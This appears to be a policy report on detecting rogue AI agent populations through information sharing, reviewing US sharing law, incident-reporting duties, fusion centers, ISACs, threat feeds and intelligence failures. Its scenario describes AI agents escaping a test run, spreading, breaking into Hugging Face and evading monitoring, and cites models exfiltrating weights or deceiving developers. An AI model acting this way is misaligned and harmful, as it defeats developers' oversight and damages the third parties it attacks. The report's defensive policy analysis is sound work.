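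A lapse doesn't make sharing illegal. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Cyber Tip-Sharing Platform to Stay Online if Law Lapses* (2025) reported that CISA planned to keep its indicator service running through the first lapse. In MeriTalk's *Shutdown leaves cyber info sharing in legal limbo experts warn*, a former senior official at the agency said that information companies had already shared would stay protected. But anyone with a new indicator would have to talk to the company's lawyers before sending it, which would add to the detection delay.

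In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the information-sharing law in the annual defense bill. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders have to share information faster, and that companies will do so only if they are sure of their legal position. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill contains the renewal and the Senate version does not.

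The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only with an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He told Roll Call that the amendment would prevent the government from "sending the FBI to Facebook and threatening them." Paul objects to the agency CISA's attempts to influence moderation of posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election under President Biden, whose administration denied restricting free speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the law with the agency, which has the same initials.

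Peters is right that the two are separate. The act deals with attacks on computer systems, and its definition of a threat excludes anything the First Amendment protects. But Paul's concern would apply to a search for rogue agents. Researchers found the agents on DseWiki from text the agents had posted there. An official looking for more might ask a social network about accounts whose posts seem machine-written, and some of those accounts would belong to people.

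There is little evidence so far that the uncertainty has harmed sharing. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change," although he thought it might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. That would most affect the AI developers and payment firms a rogue-agent hub would need, because many of them would be joining for the first time, perhaps through the planned AI-ISAC. Security firms have exchanged indicators for years and can continue out of habit. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on November 20 that experts saw uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools.

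### Duties to report

Some laws require reports instead of permitting them. The table compares those most likely to apply to a rogue agent or its victims.

| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident," such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
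| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | A "serious incident," such as a death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
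| US rule on critical infrastructure, pending | Covered organizations in sectors such as energy and health care | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a ransom payment |

The pending rule would carry out a 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule, which has been under White House review since October 1. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

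The European code comes closest to describing a rogue population. Developers that have signed it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and one of its examples is a model copying out its own weights. California's definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

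#### Why these duties miss the early fragments

The institutions in the invented case could all lawfully report nothing, because none of the four records would trigger any of these duties and the $340 payment is too small to require a suspicious activity report.

The Hugging Face break-in did real damage but injured nobody, so under California's definition OpenAI would apparently have had to report it only if the agents' conduct met the strict test for deception. The posts on DseWiki, which critics accused OpenAI of staying silent about, were even further from the reporting threshold. A model small enough to spread on household devices would probably fall outside California's law, because training one takes far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

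New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline matter less than they seem to, because both start only after somebody has recognized an incident. The shorter limit is still clearly better. If agents doubled every three days, their population would double in 72 hours and grow 32-fold in 15 days. But OpenAI announced its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, well inside either limit, and most of the delay came before that discovery.

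A reporting duty triggered by suspicion could have worked sooner. If OpenAI had had to report the unusual scanning of June 27 within 72 hours, an outside body would have known about it by June 30, 11 days before agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. But OpenAI's on-call staff thought the test run could safely continue, so they might not have considered the scanning suspicious enough to report. A rule that covered every such alert would include the scanning, but the recipient would also get many harmless reports, as FinCEN already does under the duty to file suspicious activity reports.

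The pending critical infrastructure rule takes a middle course. Its 72-hour reporting period starts when an organization reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so the organization can't wait for a full investigation before reporting. Only serious enough incidents qualify, and many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope.

Congress could also require some companies to share indicators before anyone has confirmed an incident. The Congressional Research Service lists cloud providers and cybersecurity firms as candidates because they collect threat information from many customers. Such a requirement would cover earlier evidence than any duty in the table. It would still not cover the quiet cloud account unless Congress also widened the definition of a threat.

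On November 9, CISA introduced a reporting form with more detailed questions about the type of incident and the intruder's behavior, which it hopes will help it connect incidents that look separate. The form uses the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' methods. It would help with attacks that victims have noticed and chosen to report, but a list of known methods has no obvious place for a customer that merely seems to have no person behind it.

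### How much more the law should allow

The argument for broader sharing is that early signals are weak alone and may become convincing only when combined. If the law lets institutions share only what already looks like an attack, they will have to wait for an attack before they can combine those signals.

The privacy argument also rests on the weakness of these signals. If institutions shared records because of one or two of them, nearly all the customers affected would be innocent. These customers would not know their records had been shared, so they could not correct a mistake such as a false merge, which is more likely for people who share an IP address with hundreds of strangers. Secret files on customers might also be used for other purposes, and a government that had collected them to look for AI agents could easily search them for people.

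Privacy was also a main concern when Congress debated the 2015 Act. The Congressional Research Service reports that inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, have not found in recent reviews that anyone shared personal information in violation of the Act. But the information shared under the Act is mostly technical details about attacks, and the government supplies much of it. Account histories, payments and conversations with a model reveal far more about a person, so the reviews are little evidence of how safely a hub would handle them.

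Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by letting institutions start with steps that reveal less. Institutions could share hourly totals, which name nobody, and then use private set intersection to count the flagged accounts they have in common. They would disclose an account's details only if it appeared on several lists, and would delete the rest after a fixed time. Investigators would miss some early cases, because an agent flagged by only one institution would never reach the later steps. A new law could protect each step explicitly, whereas the 2015 Act leaves companies to work out whether a list of merely odd accounts counts as threat indicators or customer information.

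## How well fusion centers and sharing groups have worked

Even if the law protected every step, a hub would have to turn what it received into warnings that somebody used. The United States has tried to do this with other threats since the late 1990s, and the results have varied widely.

### Fusion centers

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, states and large cities set up fusion centers so that local police could pass on signs of terrorism and get federal warnings in return. There are now about 80. They take in police reports, federal bulletins and tips from the public. State and local analysts look for connections among them, often alongside staff from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The centers write bulletins for local police, help with individual cases and send intelligence reports to Washington.

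In October 2012 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the findings of a two-year inquiry into fusion centers. Its staff read 610 draft reports that DHS officers at the centers had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS had canceled 188 of them, or 31%, often because they contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules that protect Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Of the 386 unclassified reports it published, only 94 related to terrorism. Most of these appeared months after the officers had filed them, and more than a quarter seemed to duplicate a faster FBI process. The subcommittee found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt an active plot.

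That last finding does not prove the centers were ineffective, because terrorist plots are rare and even excellent centers might have found none in 13 months. The cancellations and delays are harder to excuse, because they don't depend on the number of plots.

Some of the drafts recorded lawful behavior. Security Magazine described one about a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, and others about Americans who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting. An officer who has no clear idea what early terrorist activity looks like may report whatever seems unfamiliar. An analyst looking for rogue agents could similarly mistake customers for them just because they write like machines or work at night.

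DHS could not say how much the fusion center program had cost. Estimates of federal spending ranged from less than $300 million to $1.4 billion, and state and local governments had spent additional money.

DHS replied that the inquiry was outdated, inaccurate and too focused on the information the centers produced, and that it ignored how local governments benefited from working with federal intelligence officials. The subcommittee's parent committee also defended the centers, saying they had played a "significant role in many recent terrorism cases," according to the ACLU's *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, which criticized that defense. DHS had a point about the inquiry's focus, because a police department that gets faster answers from the FBI benefits even if it never files a useful report. But a hub meant to combine fragments of information should be judged mainly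 on the quality of what it produces.

Later reviews were more favorable but did not settle how well the centers worked. Staff of the House Homeland Security Committee visited 32 centers and concluded in 2013 that the centers were improving but had not reached their potential. DHS's own capability scores for the centers rose from an average of 76.8 out of 100 in 2011 to 91.7 in 2013. Those scores mostly reflected whether a center had things like approved plans and trained staff, so a center could score well without ever connecting two reports.

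### ISACs

In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure that encouraged private companies to set up a center for sharing information about threats. Industries instead each created their own, known as information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). Members of a typical ISAC send it indicators and attack reports. Its analysts check these, remove the sender's identifying details on request, and send out alerts. Members can label each item to limit how far others may pass it on.

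FS-ISAC, which financial firms set up in 1999, is the strongest case for sharing groups. From September 2012, attackers spent months flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic. They attacked in waves, so a bank that had just been hit could describe the traffic through FS-ISAC to the banks that might be next. The warnings were useful because those banks could adjust their filters the same day.

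Banks have advantages that few other industries share. They face the same criminals, the large ones have security staff around the clock, and customers who lose confidence in one bank may worry about the rest. Banks were also used to pooling suspicions about money laundering. But much of the evidence that FS-ISAC works comes from its members and its own staff, and we can't know how the 2012 attacks would have gone without it.

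#### Why members take more than they give

Sharing groups are prone to free riding, in which members use what others contribute but contribute little themselves. Suppose a bank discovers a server that criminals are using. Preparing a report costs the bank $400 in analyst and lawyer time and saves each of the 200 other members an average of $20. The others save $4,000 in total, but the bank gains none of it. If all 201 members shared one such report, each would be $3,600 better off, but a member that kept quiet while the others shared would be $4,000 better off.

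The true cost can be much higher than $400, because a report may reveal that the bank was careless or prompt a question from a regulator. An AI developer's report might be an admission that its own agents had broken into somebody's systems.

Members that receive alerts but report little aren't always free riding. A small credit union with no security team has little to report, and sending it alerts takes the group almost no effort. Silence does harm when it comes from members with important records. In a hub for tracking rogue agents, these would be a few cloud providers and AI developers, so if even one didn't share its records, the hub could miss most of a population.

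Some groups make contribution a condition of membership. The Cyber Threat Alliance requires its members to share a minimum amount of intelligence and scores what they submit. A quota keeps everyone contributing, but it can encourage members to send whatever is easiest to collect. Scoring helps only if it gives more credit for a rare, well-explained observation than for a thousand IP addresses of ordinary scanners.

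#### How little threat feeds overlap

Companies can also buy threat information as a feed, a continually updated list of indicators. In 2020, researchers led by Xander Bouwman compared the feeds of two leading vendors and found that they shared almost no indicators with each other or with four large free feeds. Even for 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track, the overlap averaged only 2.5% to 4%. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other, on average. A team led by Vector Guo Li had found in 2019 that many free and commercial feeds also had little in common.

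Small overlaps between threat feeds suggest that each vendor sees only a small part of an attacker's infrastructure. If two vendors each list 1,000 of an attacker's servers, with 30 appearing on both lists, and each found its servers independently, the attacker has about 33,000 servers (1,000 × 1,000 ÷ 30). Together, the vendors would have found only about 6% of them. The real total could be much lower than 33,000, because vendors look in different places and some of their entries are probably wrong.

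Pooling is useful because nearly everything in a second feed is new. But a hub that waited for two members to report the same indicator before acting would discard more than nine tenths of what it received. It would do better to look for other things the reports have in common, such as timing or targets, and to weigh single-source reports by how reliable the source has been.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

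CISA started its computer-to-computer service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), in 2016. Companies, federal agencies, state and foreign governments and ISACs can join for free. A participant's software submits an indicator, and AIS distributes it through one of three collections: one for federal agencies, one for all participants and one for organizations that have signed a further agreement.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information before the 2015 Act, and concludes that the policies and actions under the Act helped sharing. The history of AIS is less encouraging. The yearly figures, from the DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), count indicators together with defensive measures, such as instructions for blocking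 an attack.

| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation and the volume of items shared hardly move together. Half the participants left in 2021, but the volume fell by only 18%. The next year participation fell by a tenth, while the volume fell by 92% because one federal agency that had supplied about nine million items stopped sharing. The Record reported that the agency cited unspecified security concerns.

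The recovery in 2024 was just as lopsided. A private cybersecurity platform joined that March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89% of the items in the public collection and 83% of those in the federal one. Without it, the year's total would have been about two million. The Congressional Research Service's observation that most indicators come from government agencies therefore doesn't hold for 2024, though it could become true again if the platform left.

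FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributed the decline mainly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. The agency began writing one in September 2024. The quality of the shared information had been a problem for longer. In 2020 the inspector general urged CISA to hire more staff for training and outreach, and DHS OIG (2022) still found limited progress in improving the information. Companies have little reason to stay in a sharing service, even a free one, if it sends them millions of stale or unexplained addresses.

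Only ten of the 135 AIS participants that the inspector general approached gave any feedback. All ten were private organizations, and they said AIS was useful and effective, but satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. The number of participants somewhat understates the service's reach, since an ISAC counts as one participant and may forward what it receives to hundreds of firms.

AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, which came to about $114,000 per participant in 2024. CISA told the inspector general that it would weigh the service's costs and benefits by June 2026 if the act expired. In October the agency set out a yearlong review of its capabilities as it rebuilds after staffing cuts, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026).

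#### Whether the formats can describe an agent

AIS and many other sharing systems rely on two standards. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a format for describing a threat so that software can read it. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is a set of rules for sending those descriptions between computers. TAXII would carry a report about a rogue agent as easily as any other, so the difficulty is in describing the agent in STIX.

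A STIX report consists of objects and the links between them. In the invented case, the cloud provider could create one object for the server's address, another for the customer's account and a third for the probing of the library, then link them. It could add the time and a confidence score from 0 to 100. STIX can also describe simple sequences, such as one event following another within ten minutes, with the pair recurring five times.

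STIX 2.1, approved in 2021, has no standard object for an AI agent, a prompt, an API key or a payment. Its "threat actor" object is for people, groups or organizations believed to have malicious intent, so it poorly fits a population of agents with nobody in charge. A provider could report that no person seems to be behind an account, but only in a free-text description that the recipient's software could not compare with others.

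The standard does allow users to define new objects and fields. An extension for agents could cover the model in use, the tools called and the chain of delegation. It would be little use until many recipients adopted it, because software generally ignores fields it doesn't recognize.

STIX already has more features for weighing evidence than many of its users need. An institution can record that it looked for an indicator and did not find it, which would let a hub distinguish a negative result from a missing report. A report can also name its original source, which would help to catch circular reporting. The confidence score records how sure the sender is that the information is correct, but a hub would also need to know how often ordinary customers produce the same signal. The extension should include that rate too.

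### The Conficker Working Group

In 2009 a temporary coalition dealt with Conficker, a problem much closer to a rogue agent population. Conficker was a worm that spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. It appeared on November 21, 2008, four weeks after Microsoft had released a fix that many users never installed. Sensors at SRI International, a research institute, had been recording break-in attempts from about 3,000 infected computers an hour, mostly because of older worms. The number was 115,000 an hour fifteen hours after it began to rise.

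Every day, each computer infected with the Conficker worm generated the same list of 250 random-looking domain names and tried to contact them. The worm's author could send the computers instructions by registering any one of those names. Researchers analyzed the worm's code and learned how it generated the list, which let them predict the names for any future date. If they registered all 250 names first, the author could not send the computers instructions.

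No organization could do this alone. In late 2008 the security company FireEye had used the same tactic against another network of infected computers, called Srizbi, but after about two weeks it could no longer afford to continue. The names on Conficker's list had eight different endings, such as .com and .info, and different registries controlled them. Verisign, Neustar and Afilias managed five of the most common endings, so their cooperation covered a large part of the problem. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, waived its fees. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the Shadowserver Foundation also joined, and China's registry agreed to block the names under .cn.

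The coalition pointed the registered names at its own servers, known as sinkholes. Infected computers that tried to reach the author contacted a sinkhole instead, and it recorded their addresses. Members pooled this data at Georgia Tech because competing companies trusted a university more than one another. Some members limited how others could use the data they contributed.

#### What the coalition achieved

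By February 12, 2009, the day it announced itself, the group had registered every name on the list for the next ten days. The worm's author responded with a new version that would generate 50,000 names a day from April 1, under more than a hundred countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world, some of which needed court orders or had never dealt with such a request. Most cooperated, and on April 1 the group blocked all the names.

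The main account of the effort is *Conficker Working Group* (2011), which The Rendon Group, a contractor, wrote for DHS from interviews with 15 members. All but one thought the working group had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and keeping its author from using it for a major attack. They were judging their own work, and core members also reviewed the draft. It's unclear how hard the worm's author was trying. The report suggests that the publicity may have scared the author off, and that some researchers thought the worm was a decoy. Still, the registrations cut off a route the worm was built to use.

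#### What went wrong

The coalition against the Conficker worm formed slowly. Researchers were discussing the worm on security mailing lists within weeks, but the group's list opened only on January 28, 68 days after Conficker appeared. By late December, SRI had already estimated that the worm had infected 1 to 1.5 million computers. Most early members knew one another from previous efforts, which let them trust each other quickly but left out people who could have helped. One researcher who joined more than a month late said nobody had invited them.

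Blocking also had to be nearly perfect. In March, human error let two or three names slip through (The Rendon Group gives both figures), and more computers received the new version, bringing the total to nearly a million. The new version could pass updates directly from one infected computer to another. On April 8, a week after the group had blocked every name, the author used that route to install spam software and fake security alerts. Agents that communicated directly with each other could escape a blockade in the same way.

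Members considered the cleanup of infected computers their biggest failure. At least five million were still infected when The Rendon Group wrote its account. The sinkholes showed which addresses were infected, but only internet providers could identify the customers behind them. Members contacted those providers through personal acquaintances rather than through an organized process. Some members thought the group should have worked on cleanup from the start, while others thought it had never been achievable.

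The US government joined the discussion but contributed little. Staff from US-CERT, the national CERT, joined the mailing list only in mid-March, and most members who commented said information flowed to the government but not back. Officials also presented members' research in classified briefings without naming its source, which annoyed the researchers and created a risk of circular reporting.

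By late March the list had grown to at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, and some members worried that the author was among them. The group split into smaller teams, which worked better but did not always tell each other what they were doing. Nearly everyone was a volunteer with another job, so nobody could be ordered to double-check a list of domains. Many members burned out, and members later recommended having two or three paid staff for the daily work and a plan for a long effort.

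### What separated the useful hubs from the rest

The Conficker group and the banks in 2012 knew what they were fighting, so any member could tell whether a new observation mattered. The Conficker group could also check every day whether it had registered all the domain names. Officers at fusion centers had the vaguer task of reporting anything that might point to terrorism, and a third of their drafts were unusable. AIS avoids that problem by accepting mostly technical details, but large numbers of these don't necessarily provide a useful warning.

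Results also depended on whether the recipients could act on the information. A registry could block a domain and a bank could filter traffic within hours. The Conficker group had no such power over infected computers and failed to deal with them. A hub for warnings about rogue agents would therefore need cloud providers, payment firms and AI developers as working members, with staff on call who could suspend an account.

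Relying on a few large members is efficient but fragile. Three registry companies made the first blockade possible, but AIS lost nearly all its data when one agency left. Large members are more likely to stay if they get something in return. The companies fighting Conficker got access to the sinkhole data, protection for their own customers and good publicity. An AI developer might similarly want to hear early if its model's outputs or its customers' stolen keys had turned up elsewhere.

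None of these successes involved recognizing an unfamiliar threat from pieces of evidence that each looked harmless. Conficker was, in one researcher's words, "hard to avoid" by the time the group formed, and banks could see for themselves that their websites were down. Of the four, only fusion centers were built mainly to find a threat before it was obvious, and they have the weakest record. A hub that had to notice forty quiet agents would have a task more like theirs than the Conficker group's, at least until somebody found a clear example of what to look for.

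## Why intelligence agencies failed to connect what they had

National intelligence agencies have tried to recognize attacks in advance for much longer than fusion centers have, and official inquiries have documented several of the agencies' failures in detail. In three American cases, warnings failed for different main reasons. Before Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, officials had relevant information but could not pick it out from everything else. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, agencies often failed to pass on what they knew. Before the attempted bombing of an airliner on December 25, 2009, analysts could look up most of the relevant information, but nobody put it together. Each case involved all three problems to some degree.

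### Pearl Harbor

In 1941 American codebreakers could read Japan's secret diplomatic messages. After talks between the two countries stalled in late November, officials knew an attack was coming somewhere, yet the raid on the US fleet in Hawaii on December 7 surprised them. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) gives what is still the best-known explanation, which is that signals of the attack were mixed with a great deal of noise, and only later events showed which was which.

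Much of the noise was true information about something else. Officials thought Southeast Asia was the most likely target, and Japan did attack Malaya and the Philippines within hours of Pearl Harbor. In September, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which part of the harbor each warship was in, and the codebreakers translated the request in October. Tokyo was also asking about ships in other ports, such as Manila and Panama, and might have wanted these reports whether or not it planned an attack. The request's likelihood ratio was therefore lower than it seems in retrospect.

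Secrecy was also a problem. Washington showed the decoded messages to very few people so that Japan would not learn its codes had been broken, and the commanders in Hawaii never received the September request. Even a clear warning did not always change what people did. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes a historian who wrote that "alert measures bowed to routine." In a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling called the failure a "supremely ordinary blunder" by a well-informed government (reproduced in part in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

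### September 11, 2001

In January 2000 the CIA was following several suspected al Qaeda members who had met in Kuala Lumpur, but it lost them in Bangkok. Two of them, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, flew to Los Angeles on January 15 and later took part in the September 11 hijackings. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, traces the evidence about them. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had a US visa, and in March 2000 it received a cable about Hazmi's flight. But it did not tell the FBI or put the men on the State Department's terrorist watchlist. Both were added to the list on August 24, 2001, 19 months after they first arrived and 18 days before the attacks.

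Several offices held evidence about the two men or about suspicious flight students.

| Holder | What it had | Why the information went no further |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications | Enough in its database to work out Hazmi's full name | It saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and none came |
| State Department | A record of Hazmi's visa, issued in the same city as Mihdhar's and at almost the same time | Nobody asked it to check the name |
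| CIA | Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight, and a source's statement that a leading bombing suspect had been in Kuala Lumpur | Officers handled regions, not cases, and the one responsible had moved on |
| FBI analyst in Washington | NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist site | The reports carried a notice against sharing them with criminal investigators without permission |
| FBI office in Phoenix | A theory that Bin Ladin was sending students to American flight schools | The managers it wrote to did not see the memo until after the attacks |
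| FBI office in Minneapolis | Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student it suspected of planning a hijacking | Headquarters thought the evidence too thin and limited what the office could tell aviation officials |

The people holding these pieces sometimes met but still did not combine them. On June 11, 2001, FBI and CIA staff gathered in New York to discuss al Qaeda's bombing of the Navy ship USS Cole in Yemen. An FBI analyst showed the investigators photographs from Kuala Lumpur but thought she could not share the NSA reports that would have explained why Mihdhar mattered. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him about them and he did not bring them up. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Two days after the meeting Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

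A CIA official asked an FBI colleague to reread the old cables in her free time, which started the search that finally led to the watchlist. The FBI then asked its New York office to find Mihdhar but marked the request "routine," which allowed 30 days for a response. The job went to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An experienced investigator from the Cole case wanted to help, but the FBI analyst told him that "the wall," a set of rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations, forbade it. She was mistaken, because the Cole investigation already covered the search and the NSA had approved giving him its information. People's cautious misreading of the law was a bigger obstacle than the law itself, and a company's lawyers could easily misread the 2015 information-sharing act in the same way.

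Moussaoui's case ran into a different legal problem. He knew little about flying but had paid to train on a Boeing 747 simulator, and in August immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The Minneapolis agents wanted a special intelligence warrant to search his laptop, which required showing that he was working for a foreign power. Headquarters did not think they could show this, but the evidence they needed might have been on the laptop itself. An AI developer has a similar problem if it can safely share a customer's records only after somebody has connected them to an attack.

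The CIA failed to connect some of the evidence it held. Its staff briefed their director, George Tenet, about Moussaoui on August 23, but he saw no link to al Qaeda and regarded it as an FBI case. The agency had also been reading reports since April about someone known as "Mukhtar," who seemed to be planning terrorist activities. On August 28 its Bin Ladin unit received a cable identifying Mukhtar as Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, whom a June report had described as sending recruits to the United States. Nobody connected the reports, although a nickname that appears in two sets of them is the sort of detail that record linkage depends on.

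### The Detroit airliner

In 2004, Congress created the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to analyze all the government's information about terrorism in one place. Five years later, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to detonate a bomb on a flight from Amsterdam as it descended into Detroit. The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out that the attack failed only because the bomb did not explode.

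Abdulmutallab's father had already spoken to US officials, and embassy staff in Nigeria had recommended putting the son on the No Fly List because of his suspected involvement with extremists in Yemen. Staff at the CIA and NCTC decided the evidence justified only an entry in a general database. Other intelligence reports, some of which partly identified Abdulmutallab, would have strengthened the case. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points at which the government failed to act on what it had or to look for more.

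Several of these were search failures. A CIA office searched its database for his name too narrowly and missed the key reports. An FBI analyst could not open relevant files because her computer profile was set up incorrectly. A consular officer missed his active visa, which a search by passport number or one that allowed for spelling differences would probably have found. The NSA also had a policy of not nominating people for the terrorist database when it had only partly identified them. A hub with that policy would reject most early reports about AI agents, since hardly any would include a confirmed identity.

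The committee also found that the CIA had delayed distributing one important report until after the attack, so some of the old problems with sharing information remained. But two of its members, Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, concluded that both the CIA and NCTC had access to all the relevant reports and could have connected them. NCTC's watchlisting office normally processed what other agencies sent it without researching further. Its analysts were concentrating on attacks within Yemen, and its daily report followed only the most serious threats, while no office was responsible for investigating the rest.

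NCTC told the committee that "no one entity" was solely responsible for connecting the intelligence, and it preferred a team effort without fixed roles. Chambliss and Burr agreed that several agencies should examine the same threats, because one may catch what another misses, but they wanted a single agency to be ultimately responsible. The case supports their view. Two agencies could each have followed the lead, but the overlap did not help because neither had a clear duty to follow it.

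### The trouble with "connecting the dots"

The phrase "connect the dots" suggests a children's puzzle with numbered dots and nothing else on the page. Investigators come closer to that situation than analysts do, because they know what happened. The 9/11 Commission had more than 2.5 million pages of documents, but it could go straight to the ones that mentioned the hijackers.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects estimates of its likelihood, in experiments first published in 1975 and reprinted as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, along with four possible outcomes. He told some students nothing about how the event ended, and told the others that one of the outcomes had happened, whether or not it had. All the students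 then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

English-speaking students who did not know the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2%. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also affected which facts students considered important. In a Hebrew-speaking group, those who had read that the British won rated the importance of the British officers' hard-won caution at 5.78 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won.

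Telling people to set the outcome aside did little good. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they had not known the ending, the average distortion was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when he asked them to guess what other, uninformed students had said. His *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that later work found the bias in many real settings and that warning people about it had no discernible effect. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat the original experiments, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The broader research makes the bias hard to dismiss, but its size is less certain than the first results suggested.

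The same distortion could affect judgments about the incidents of 2026. The moderator who deleted the agents' lists of links on DseWiki as spam now appears to have missed something. A fairer test would be to mix those early posts with ordinary wiki spam and ask moderators who had never heard of the case to pick out anything worth reporting.

The political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that better organization cannot prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is usually ambiguous and reforms decay once the shock of a failure has passed. He blamed leaders, who often dismiss correct warnings, more than analysts who fail to find the data. The usual remedies also have drawbacks. Assuming the worst, for instance, produces false alarms, which make the next warning less believable. In May 1973, Israel's military command considered an attack more likely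 than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff complained that after the false alarm in May he could no longer argue effectively with his intelligence officers.

A successful warning can also look like a false alarm if it leads the attacker to call off the attack. Likewise, a cloud provider that suspended forty rogue accounts early might never learn what it had prevented, and its managers might remember only the complaints. A CIA review of Betts's later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, describes him as wanting policymakers to accept that there will sometimes be a disaster.

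Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, made a similar argument against the 9/11 Commission in a 2004 review, which Postrel quotes in *Dynamist Dissent on the 9/11 Commission*. He thought there was too much information to collect and analyze in one database or a network of them, and that agencies had legitimate security reasons for limiting what they shared. He denied that the information had stayed scattered because no one person was in charge of intelligence. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) reports Posner's conclusion that efforts to prevent surprise attacks had probably already reached their limits. The Detroit case partly supports Posner, because a central body with access to everything still missed the threat. It also counts against his explanation, because a wider search for one man's name would have found key reports despite the volume.

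### Faults that needed no hindsight

The 9/11 Commission acknowledged the problem of hindsight, quoting Wohlstetter's warning that signals become clear only after the event. It admitted that it could not say whether that summer's dramatic threat reports were about the September plot. But it also listed ten missed opportunities to act against the plotters, and in at least half of them officials could have told the FBI something or added a name to a watchlist. They could have done so without foreseeing that hijacked airliners would hit buildings. In Mihdhar's case, the CIA already suspected him of belonging to a terrorist group and knew he could enter the country.

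A useful test of a fault is whether a competent supervisor would have recognized it at the time. A supervisor would have recognized that a computer profile was set up incorrectly, or that an urgent search should not go to a beginner with a 30-day deadline. It is less clear whether one would have seen a fault in the handling of the Phoenix memo. Its author was mainly worried about explosives on aircraft, and the Commission did not believe that acting on the memo would have uncovered the plot, although it might have led headquarters to take Moussaoui more seriously.

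The Commission also found that the government had not used its own methods for avoiding surprise. Since Pearl Harbor, analysts had developed a four-step procedure: imagine how an enemy might attack, list the telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities, collect information on those signs, and prepare defenses. Nobody had applied it to aircraft as weapons. A suspected terrorist learning to fly large jets would have been an obvious sign to list. That example relies partly on hindsight, but aviation security analysts had described the possibility of a suicide hijacking in writing in August 1999, while considering it unlikely.

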